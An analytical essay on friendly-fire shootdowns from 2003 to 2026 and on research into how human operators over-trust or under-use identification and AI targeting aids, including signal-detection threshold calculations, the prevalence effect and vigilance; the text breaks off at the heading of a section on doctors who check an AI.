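### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, U.S. Army Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23, 2003, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning of a hostile radar and fired at the source, which was another Patriot battery.

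This case is unusual because figures exist for the decisions as well as the deaths. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and that the batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries also attacked two friendly aircraft, which is an error in about 0.005 percent of sorties. But those two attacks made up 18 percent of the batteries' 11 engagements.

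The board stressed that the approximately 60 deployed Patriot batteries had potentially observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen at some point. The Iraqi air force did not fly during the invasion, so every crewed aircraft that a battery detected belonged to the coalition. Classifying one as an enemy aircraft would have been hard to reconcile with that fact, but classifying it as a missile was plausible because Iraq was firing missiles.

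According to the British inquiry, the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for another IFF mode. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the soldiers could not see the wider air picture. The engineers had defined an anti-radiation missile so broadly that a descending jet fitted the description. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the system would have reclassified it.

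The soldiers were supposed to catch such a mistake, but the Defense Science Board found that the Army ran Patriot largely automatically and had trained operators to trust its software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns and later wrote about them in *Patriot Wars* (2017), also blamed training that taught routine drills more than judgment. He wrote that tests had revealed classification errors before the war, but that the Army had neither fixed them nor taught crews to watch for them.

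### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on December 21, 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, Air Force Times reports.

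The jets were flying toward a carrier that was recovering its aircraft, so friendly jets were to be expected. But the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and they were expecting an attack. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and that night they had responded to American strikes sooner than planners expected. A late change had assigned more strike aircraft to air defense, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

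Much of the equipment that could have corrected this belief was failing. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and that a radar plane overhead was also having trouble. The IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The ship's display marked the two jets "unknown".

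This last detail matters because silence is evidence of a missile only if the IFF system works. Suppose 49 of every 50 objects approaching the ship are friendly jets and 1 is a missile, and a working system gets replies from 98 percent of the jets. Only about one jet will be silent for every missile, so a silent object has a roughly 50 percent chance of being a missile. If the system is down, every jet is silent, and the chance stays at 2 percent, the same as for any approaching object. In the earlier example of the missile and the two-seat fighter, the crew should fire if the chance of a missile is above about 5 percent. With the system down, a crew using that threshold would hold fire if it knew about the failure but shoot if it thought the system was working.

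Believing that all the jets had landed is even worse, because the crew then rules out friendly aircraft and will treat anything that looks at all like a missile as one.

People could still have stopped the attack. The investigation found that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group as causes. The Gettysburg was running the group's air defense but had operated with the group for only 7 of the previous 45 days.

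The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had, though they accepted that some of the causes were beyond his control. The equipment problem also went beyond one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", according to TWZ. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system.

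### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on March 1, 2026, the morning of March 2 in Kuwait. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses "mistakenly shot down" the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

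Many people first suspected that a ground-based system such as Patriot had shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. Later reports, summarized in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, described a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles while responding to activity in the air, possibly Iranian drones. Unverified video supports the view that another jet attacked them. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) concludes from the video that the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see his targets and probably used a heat-seeking missile.

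No public account explains which check failed. The pilot may have mistaken the F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s, but TWZ considers it highly improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times at close range. That argument is strong if the pilot identified each jet separately. But if he decided that the whole formation was hostile, or a ground controller told him it was, one mistake would account for all three losses.

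The risk from Iranian aircraft was real, though most of the traffic heading for Iran was probably American. Qatar shot down two Iranian strike aircraft that week. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude, and that the confusion had led to the shootdowns. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports their claim and notes that the story of the single F/A-18 remained uncorroborated. CENTCOM said in March that it was investigating, but it has not published a finding. The Congressional Research Service's October update to its list of losses still relied on CENTCOM's March report.

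Another fighter, an F-16, was lost on December 4. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that the pilot ejected after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. CENTCOM's preliminary view was that "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" had forced the ejection. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet, but an American official told the Associated Press that U.S. forces had fired on it. Abraham reports that the Pentagon has since announced that it will replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term does not identify the victim, which could make future records harder to compare with old ones.

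### How "unknown" becomes "enemy"

In each of the better-documented shootdowns, most of the aircraft around the crews that fired were friendly or civilian, but the crews had a specific reason to expect an enemy. They also took a missing or misleading transponder signal as support for what they expected.

A crew's orders can make friendly fire more or less likely. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, rules of engagement determine whether soldiers must treat an ambiguous target as friendly until proven hostile or as hostile until proven friendly. In the 1991 war, coalition commanders controlled the air so completely that they could impose very restrictive rules, and their forces shot down no friendly aircraft. But if rules are too strict, the enemy may kill more soldiers than the rules save. Some people alleged that the 1991 rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a Navy jet,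 although the Pentagon thought a ground-launched missile was the more likely cause.

A separate piece of evidence can overcome even a strong expectation. In 1991, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Radio reports had placed all the friendly vehicles behind the unit. But one gunner saw through his thermal sight that their wheels were hot, a characteristic of American infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles turned out to be carrying American scouts who had gone the wrong way. The gunner's evidence helped because it came from the vehicles themselves, while the radio reports and the direction of travel were misleading.

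During a night battle in the Second World War, the captain of the cruiser USS Montpelier received orders to fire at a target he was unsure about. He deliberately missed with his first salvo and listened to the radio for two minutes. Nobody complained, so he fired to hit. The target, an American destroyer, quickly called for him to stop and escaped damage. His test was sensible, but it didn't reveal that the ship was friendly, and it would have given a real enemy two minutes to escape or shoot back.

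The investigations can't establish that broken IFF or an expected attack makes a shootdown likely, because the Navy and the Army generally investigate the occasions when someone fired. The Gettysburg's IFF had been unreliable for weeks, and other ships had the same fault without shooting down their own aircraft. To estimate how much a broken IFF system increases the risk, investigators would also need records of the times when it was broken and crews held fire. Training exercises can provide such records if they include friendly vehicles in unexpected places. The Army began adding such vehicles after the Gulf War so that soldiers could practice not shooting.

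### What carries over to AI, and to civilians

Aegis and Patriot mainly classified objects by rules that engineers had written, such as limits on speed, altitude and flight path. A modern image classifier learns from examples. Its mistakes may be harder to anticipate, because engineers cannot read through a list of rules and notice that the definition of a missile also fits a descending jet. To correct a mistake, they would usually have to retrain the classifier and test it again for new mistakes, whereas they can simply narrow a written rule that is too broad.

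In the older cases, both people and machines made mistakes, so the record does not support a simple lesson about trusting machines less. Crew members on the Vincennes reported the wrong altitude even though the ship's computer had the right one. In the Patriot shootdowns, people accepted incorrect output from the computer. The F-15 pilots over Iraq misidentified Black Hawk helicopters by eye, and a good image classifier might have identified them correctly.

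Some of the problems in these cases also apply to AI because they depend little on how the software reaches its answer. A crew can assume the wrong base rate whether it is using a radar display or a neural network. With either system, a second person who has already heard the first person's answer is a poor check.

Lessons from friendly fire are harder to apply to civilian harm. A force can give its own vehicles transponders, record their positions and talk to their crews, but it can do none of this for civilians on the ground. Airliners do carry transponders, and Flight 655 was sending the right code when the Vincennes fired.

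In the search for 100 launchers, suppose 50 of the 9,900 other vehicles are friendly. At the halfway threshold, the system wrongly flags about 661 vehicles, of which about 3 are friendly. A perfect IFF system would remove those 3 and leave 658 false alarms, so precision would stay at 12 percent. If all but 100 of the other vehicles were friendly, the same IFF system would leave only about 7 false alarms, and precision would rise to 93 percent. IFF can therefore remove most false alarms where nearly everything other than the targets is friendly, as around an aircraft carrier, but very few in a town, where little is.

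A system that lets friendly vehicles answer an identification signal could even increase the danger to civilians. Once crews know that nearly every friendly vehicle will answer, they may feel safer firing at those that don't. A force that attacked every silent vehicle could eliminate friendly fire while killing thousands of civilians. A low rate of friendly fire is therefore poor evidence that a force identifies civilians well.

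A high rate of friendly fire is more informative, since it means that crews are making mistakes even about people who can identify themselves. But it can't be converted into a rate for civilians, because there may be many more of them near the targets, or they may be much farther away. Friendly fire is also recorded differently from attacks on civilians. A force knows when one of its jets is missing, and the pilot can explain what happened. It may never learn that the driver of a burned-out truck was a civilian, and it may reject the survivors' account, as the disputed attack on the Syrian farm laborers showed.

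Friendly-fire cases also come mostly from fast encounters, where crews had minutes or less. They are less useful for understanding planned strikes, where staff have time to check but may rely on old records. For example, a working transponder on every American jet would not have corrected an outdated entry for a school in Minab.

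## How operators come to trust or ignore an identification aid

In 2003 the Patriot crews accepted a wrong answer from their computer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence should count against it. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example, because its crew overrode correct data from the ship's own system. One operator can make both mistakes with the same aid, so simply telling operators to trust it more, or to trust it less, would reduce one mistake and increase the other.

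### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. It is distinct from two behaviors, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting on an alarm, as when an analyst opens every image the system flags. Reliance means not checking when there is no alarm, as when the analyst never looks at the unflagged images. Many researchers use "reliance" for both behaviors.

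Compliance depends mostly on precision, the share of alarms that are real. In the search for 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only 12 percent of the vehicles flagged at the halfway threshold are launchers. But of the 9,246 vehicles that the system does not flag, only about 7 are launchers, so 99.9 percent are correctly left unflagged. An analyst who learns from experience will come to doubt the system's flags but trust it when it does not flag a vehicle.

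In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty and colleagues ran a laboratory test of how people respond to warnings that are often false. People responded more slowly when a smaller share of the warnings were real. When most warnings were false, people tended to ignore them, including the real ones, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect.

Ignoring flagged images can cancel out the benefit of a high hit rate. Suppose the system flags 93 launchers, but the analyst has lost patience and opens only one flagged image in eight, picked at random. The analyst will see about 12 of those launchers. At the stricter threshold of 3.03, the system misses half of the launchers and flags only 49, along with 12 other vehicles. If the analyst trusts this shorter list enough to open every image on it, the search finds all 49, about four times as many as before.

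Ignoring flags is sometimes reasonable. At the halfway threshold, an analyst must check about eight flagged vehicles to find one launcher. That is worthwhile if a check takes a minute, but perhaps not if it means diverting a drone for an hour. Skipping flags at random is a mistake, though, because a glance at each image would show that some deserve more attention than others.

### Two thresholds for taking advice

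An operator who has their own evidence should combine it with the aid's advice. According to signal detection theory, the operator should do this by keeping two thresholds, a lower one for objects that the aid labels as targets and a higher one for objects that it does not.

The rule follows from Bayes' rule. If the aid has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, a flag multiplies the odds of a target by *h*/*f*, so the operator's own evidence can be weaker by the same factor. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*), which is less than 1 for any useful aid, so the operator's own evidence must be stronger. If β* is the likelihood ratio that the operator would require without an aid, the two new requirements are

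after a flag: β* × *f*/*h*

after no flag: β* × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*).

Suppose a reviewer checks the vehicles using radio intercepts, which are independent of the system's images. On the reviewer's scale, the average non-launcher scores 0 and the average launcher scores 2 (a *d′* of 2). If a false engagement and a miss are equally bad, the best thresholds are as follows.

| Base rate | With no aid | After a flag | After no flag |
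| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | −0.32 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.78 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 1.98 | 4.62 |

The gap between the last two columns is 2.64 in every row. It depends on how good the aid is and how good the reviewer's own evidence is:

gap = ln[*h*(1 − *f*)/(*f*(1 − *h*))]/*d′*,

where *d′* is the reviewer's. A useless aid, which flags targets and non-targets equally often, gives a gap of zero. The base rate moves both thresholds together. When half the vehicles are launchers, the reviewer should accept a flagged vehicle even if its radio evidence is slightly weaker than that of the average non-launcher. When 1 percent are, the radio evidence for a flagged vehicle has to be about as strong as it is for the average launcher.

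At the 1 percent base rate, a reviewer who follows this rule approves 47 launchers and 16 other vehicles. Those 16 false alarms and the launchers the reviewer misses add up to about 68 errors. A reviewer who ignored the system and used only the radio evidence would make 95 errors, nearly all missed launchers. One who approved every flag would make 668, nearly all false alarms.

An operator relies on the aid too much if their two thresholds are too far apart, and too little if they are too close together. If the operator looks at the same image as the system, both will tend to make the same mistakes, so the thresholds should be closer together than the formula gives.

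People shift their decision thresholds in a firefight without calculating them. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), volunteers played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation and tried to shoot only enemies. They became much more reluctant to shoot when friendly figures began to appear with misleading features, and slightly more willing when enemy figures did. Their ability to tell friends from enemies did not change.

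Operators' expectations also affect what they report. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defense research project, describes a simulated village patrol by 28 army reservists. When their briefing warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more figures as hostile, but they were no better at spotting the real enemies and misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals.

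### How well people judge an imperfect aid

To set the two thresholds correctly, an operator has to know how good the aid is. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) is the best-known early test. Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at the Fort Sill army base in Oklahoma and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had help from an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Students over-used the aid at a rate of 0.27 and under-used it at a rate of 0.13, and over-use was more common at every level of reliability.

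How often each mistake is possible determines whether automation bias is the bigger problem, as people often cite this result to show. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time would be wrong on about 23 of the 226 slides. If the over-use rate is a share of the slides where the aid was wrong, and the under-use rate a share of those where it was right, a student would accept about 6 of the 23 wrong answers and reject about 26 of the 203 right ones. With an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, over-use would be the more common mistake, at about 24 slides against 18. So even people who lean toward over-use can make more mistakes by ignoring a good aid than by trusting it.

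The students may have had little idea how good their aid was. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, tested whether it helps to tell people this. The 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without an aid that displayed "friend" or "unknown", like a rifle-mounted version of IFF. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was.

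The researchers measured how much people used the aid by comparing each person's actual threshold with the best one for that aid. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately. Those who had to work it out for themselves found this difficult. Bryant summarizes the results this way: people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to use it, but believing it reliable had little direct correlation with using it. A person could therefore be roughly right about the aid's reliability and still use it badly.

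Chance explains part of the difficulty. Suppose one aid's alerts are right 90 percent of the time and another's 70 percent. After ten alerts, there is a 15 percent chance that the worse aid has made at most one mistake, and a 26 percent chance that the better one has made at least two. An operator judging from ten alerts could mistake the worse aid for the better one.

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 drone operators a target-identification aid in an Army flight simulator. One group's aid had 10 percent false alerts and the other's had 30 percent, and the operators had to verify each target. The researchers expected a clear difference in trust between the groups but did not find one. The most tired operators distinguished more sharply between the two aids, but this result may well be due to chance, because 22 people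 spread over two aids and three levels of fatigue left fewer than four per combination on average.

Operators may also judge an aid on misleading evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that trust falls when an aid makes a mistake on a target that the operator finds easy. This is reasonable if the aid and the operator find the same targets easy. But an image model can fail on an obvious truck and still be excellent at finding launchers under camouflage nets, and an operator who stops using it because of the truck will lose that help.

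In a target-detection task with 41 participants, people were more willing to comply with an aid described as an expert when its stated confidence was high (Spain and Bliss, 2009, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*). Relying on stated confidence is sensible only if that confidence is justified, and it may not be when targets are rarer than in the aid's training data.

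Better displays can help. In a third experiment in the Canadian project, an on-screen symbol faded as the aid became less reliable, and people became better at telling friends from enemies. People also used the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability information with the identification instead of showing them separately. But someone has to know the aid's reliability to display it, and it may be unknown for a new area or a new enemy.

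### Rifle-mounted aids that recognize friends

Most of these studies used simulations, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), a Virginia Tech thesis published by the Army Research Laboratory, used live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles at pop-up targets 75 to 200 meters away. Each run had ten enemy targets and five friendly ones, distinguishable only by camouflage pattern, and each target stayed up for three or four seconds. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light.

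In some runs the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to query the target, and they heard "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The perfect version of the aid recognized all five friends. The faulty version, which Kogler called 60 percent reliable, recognized three and returned "unknown" for the other two and for all ten enemies. The soldiers knew before each run which version they had.

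| Light through the goggles | Friends shot at, no aid | Friends shot at, faulty aid | Friends shot at, perfect aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 0% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 0% |

With the perfect aid, the soldiers did not shoot at any of the 180 friendly targets. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten under all conditions, and they took 3.3 seconds to fire with the aid and 3.4 without it. Querying the aid took 1.9 seconds, but they then decided faster.

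Kogler blames over-use for the friendly fire that remained with the faulty aid. In the dark, the soldiers relied on the headset more than on their eyes, and they fired when it failed to recognize a friend. The raw data suggest that over-use had a smaller effect. The faulty aid failed to recognize two friends in each run, and no soldier shot at more than two friends in a run. If those were the friends they shot at, soldiers wearing the darkest goggles fired at 71 percent of the unrecognized friends, compared with 68 percent of friends when they had no aid. With the clearest goggles, they fired at 38 percent, compared with 33 percent. They were only slightly more likely to shoot after hearing "unknown" than with no aid, and they apparently never shot after hearing "friend."

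It isn't clear that the soldiers should have held back more. In each run, the faulty aid answered "unknown" for ten enemies and two friends, so the odds were 5 to 1 that an unknown target was an enemy. A soldier who could see nothing should fire at those odds unless shooting a friend is more than five times as bad as sparing an enemy. Kogler told the soldiers to shoot all enemies on sight and to minimize attacks on friends and noncombatants, but didn't say how bad one error was relative to the other, so nobody can say whether they used the aid too much.

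An "unknown" would be much less likely to be an enemy in a town where most people are civilians without transponders. If the soldier faced 10 enemies, 2 unrecognized friends and 88 civilians, only 10 percent of the unknowns would be enemies. A soldier who kept the habits of the shooting range would be like the crews who treated a silent transponder as a sign of an enemy.

A different aid shows the positions of friendly troops on a map. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) compared a handheld version of this tracker with a rifle-mounted device that lit up blue when pointed at a friend. In a simulation with 24 participants, both aids greatly reduced mistaken shots at friends and slightly increased correct shots at enemies. But the tracker made participants more inclined to shoot, while those using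 the rifle device stayed cautious.

The researchers then made the tracker show positions that were ten seconds old and tested it on another 24 people. Mistaken shots at friends rose significantly, while correct shots at enemies hardly changed. Warning the participants about the delay did not solve the problem.

This is compatible with the finding by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands that telling people an aid's reliability helps, because reliability is easier to act on than the age of a map. Someone who knows that an aid often fails to recognize friends can demand more evidence before shooting, but knowing that a map is ten seconds old doesn't tell them where a friend has gone. At a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second, the friend could be anywhere within 15 meters of the marked position. The safe response would have been to treat every figure near a friendly marker as a possible friend, but the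 participants mostly did not do this, and it would have been hard to do in a few seconds.

### Random advice and the West Point cadets

More recent experiments have tested what people do when a machine contradicts them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had people identify figures as enemies or civilians under uncertainty and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its response carried no information. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their performance fell substantially. When it agreed, they became more confident.

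Random advice does the most harm to people who are good at the task. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, the machine disagrees half the time, and the person gives in to 60 percent of the disagreements, the person's accuracy falls to 58 percent. Someone who was guessing would lose no accuracy. But the experiment does not show that people would defer as much to a machine after learning that its advice was random, or when they could check the answer themselves.

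In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a series of aircraft identification tasks. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier half of the tasks, they could check the advice. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

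In the easier tasks with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

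These results support the idea that training helps people match their trust in an aid to its actual quality. The cadets take courses on AI and on military decision-making, and they scored higher than the public on knowledge of AI. They were enthusiastic about its uses but on balance doubted that it is more accurate than people, while the public on balance believed it is. A general distrust of machines would not explain why the cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing.

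However, West Point selects its cadets, so they may have been more careful than the public before taking any course. They were also more often male and answered three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. They got 77 percent of the practice tasks right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who already know the answer need advice less. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice tasks measure skill only crudely. To isolate the effect of training, they would have to give it to a random half of the cadets and compare the two halves.

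The "extensive testing" was also only a label. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets' response would be sensible in real life, where testing is usually evidence of reliability. But a manufacturer's unfounded claim of extensive testing might therefore influence them more than it influences the public.

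Algorithm aversion appeared to be much more common than automation bias. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The comparison includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include trials where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to switch, but would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

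Other evidence suggests that people reject good advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The participants relied too little on both. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own opinion. Wilson and colleagues describe Army drone operators who reject a highly reliable automatic landing system and land by hand, which involves a complex checklist and leaves more room for error.

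A little training could even make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the 9,000-person survey that supplied their public sample. It found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. A one-hour course on AI might make soldiers who know nothing about it overconfident, so anyone who introduces one should test its effect on decisions as well as on knowledge.

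### Applying the results to a search for rare targets

Targets were common in nearly all these experiments. In Kogler's, two-thirds were enemies. Habits that work well under these conditions can fail badly when targets are rare. Suppose the reviewer with the radio intercepts trained on an even mix of launchers and other vehicles and learned the best thresholds for that mix, −0.32 and 2.32. With these thresholds, the reviewer would have been right about 95 percent of the time in training. If the reviewer keeps them in the search where only 1 percent of the vehicles are launchers, they will approve 95 launchers and about 508 other vehicles. Both thresholds are too low for this search, although the gap between them is still correct and the aid and the reviewer's eyesight are no worse.

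Experience may not correct operators who trust an identification aid too much or too little. Researchers can tell participants in an experiment at once whether they were right, but analysts in a war often have no ground truth to learn from and have to rely on what others say about the system.

Unlike AI target detectors, the rifle aids also give a positive answer when the soldier should hold fire, so trusting them too much might spare an enemy who had captured a transponder. A positive answer from a launcher detector is a reason to attack, and trusting it too much can kill the people in a truck mistaken for a launcher. The success of the perfect friend-identifier in Kogler's experiment is good evidence for fitting friendly troops with transponders, but it provides very little evidence of how soldiers would treat a computer-vision model that labels vehicles as targets.

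Most participants were students or other volunteers who risked nothing by being wrong. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade just for completing the survey. Real stakes could make people more careful or more willing to let a machine decide. Pearson et al. (2016) cite a study of 40 people who relied on automation more heavily when the risk in the scenario was higher, but they criticize its methods and small sample, so the direction of the effect is still uncertain.

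Studying soldiers on exercise would be more informative, but researchers have had trouble arranging it. The Canadian project planned a field test but had to abandon it, because organizers build exercises around training goals and are reluctant to change them for an experiment. Bryant considered a large exercise in Florida in July 2008. The forward air controllers there, who direct aircraft onto targets and are central to identifying them, took part as exercise staff, so they produced no data.

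## Why human reviewers miss a machine's rare errors

A system that searches 10,000 vehicles for 100 launchers has to find something rare. A reviewer who sees only the vehicles it flags has to find the wrong flags. If the system is good, most of the flagged vehicles are launchers, so wrong flags are rare, and they become rarer as the system improves.

Suppose a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss. At the best threshold for that ratio, the system flags 21 launchers and, on average, 0.7 other vehicles, so about one flag in 31 is wrong. A much better system, with a *d′* of 5 instead of 3, would flag 87 launchers and 0.5 other vehicles at its own best threshold, so only about one flag in 170 would be wrong. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each flag, the pace Army leaders hoped a team of 20 could reach, would see a wrong flag about every 37 minutes with the first system and every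 3.4 hours with the second.

At the halfway threshold, most flags are wrong, and the cry-wolf effect is a bigger danger than rare errors. These errors become the main difficulty only after a force has solved the cry-wolf problem with a stricter threshold or a better detector.

### The prevalence effect

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first studied it in visual search in 2005, with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same pattern with letters, road hazards and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*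 cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and U.S. airport screeners.

The most realistic test, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), took place in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1 percent of all the images the radiologists read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the images showed cancer.

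The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic (15 of 50) and 12 percent in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were clearly visible to someone who expected to see cancer. The settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, because the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, though people may also concentrate harder when they know someone is scoring them.

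Part of the effect is a shift in the threshold. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, which lowers both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. In the hospital study, the false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, though the difference could be due to chance. The calculated discriminability, *d′*, is about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If *d′* had stayed at 1.8 and only the threshold had moved, misses would have risen to about 17 percent instead of the observed 30. So the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal mammograms in the clinic. However, the false-alarm rate there comes from only 50 normal mammograms, and an earlier laboratory study found no effect of rarity on the area under the ROC curve.

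People may see less because they stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low "quitting threshold", meaning that after many images without a target, searchers inspect less of each one before they answer that nothing is there. It cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked directly at more than a third of the cancers they missed. Someone who has pressed the same button a hundred times may also press it again out of habit before they have finished looking. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue that inattention is the main cause. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of the trials, and tracked how often the searchers' minds wandered.

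These explanations probably apply to someone who approves targets too, but a radiologist has to search the whole image, while the yellow box on a targeting screen shows the reviewer where to look. The box should make it easier to notice that the object inside it is a bus, but it may make it harder to notice evidence outside it, such as a playground next to the building.

Some reluctance to reject is also reasonable. If 3 percent of recommendations are wrong and the two kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer should reject a recommendation only when the evidence against it is at least about 32 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones (97/3). If a false engagement is ten times as bad as losing a real target, that threshold falls to about 3 times. A reviewer who has adjusted to how rare errors are, but not to the greater harm of a false engagement, will approve too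 many targets.

### Attention over a long watch

Separate research concerns vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional signal. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a hand like a clock's for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Vigilance experiments use brief signals, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Wolfe's volunteers could also look for as long as they liked, yet still missed rare targets. Reviewers in targeting do both kinds of work. An analyst watching live drone video can miss a child who crosses the picture for two seconds. One who approves still images from a list has time to look again, at least in principle,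 and is more likely to fail by looking too briefly. Shorter shifts would probably help the analyst watching video more.

### Doctors who check an AI

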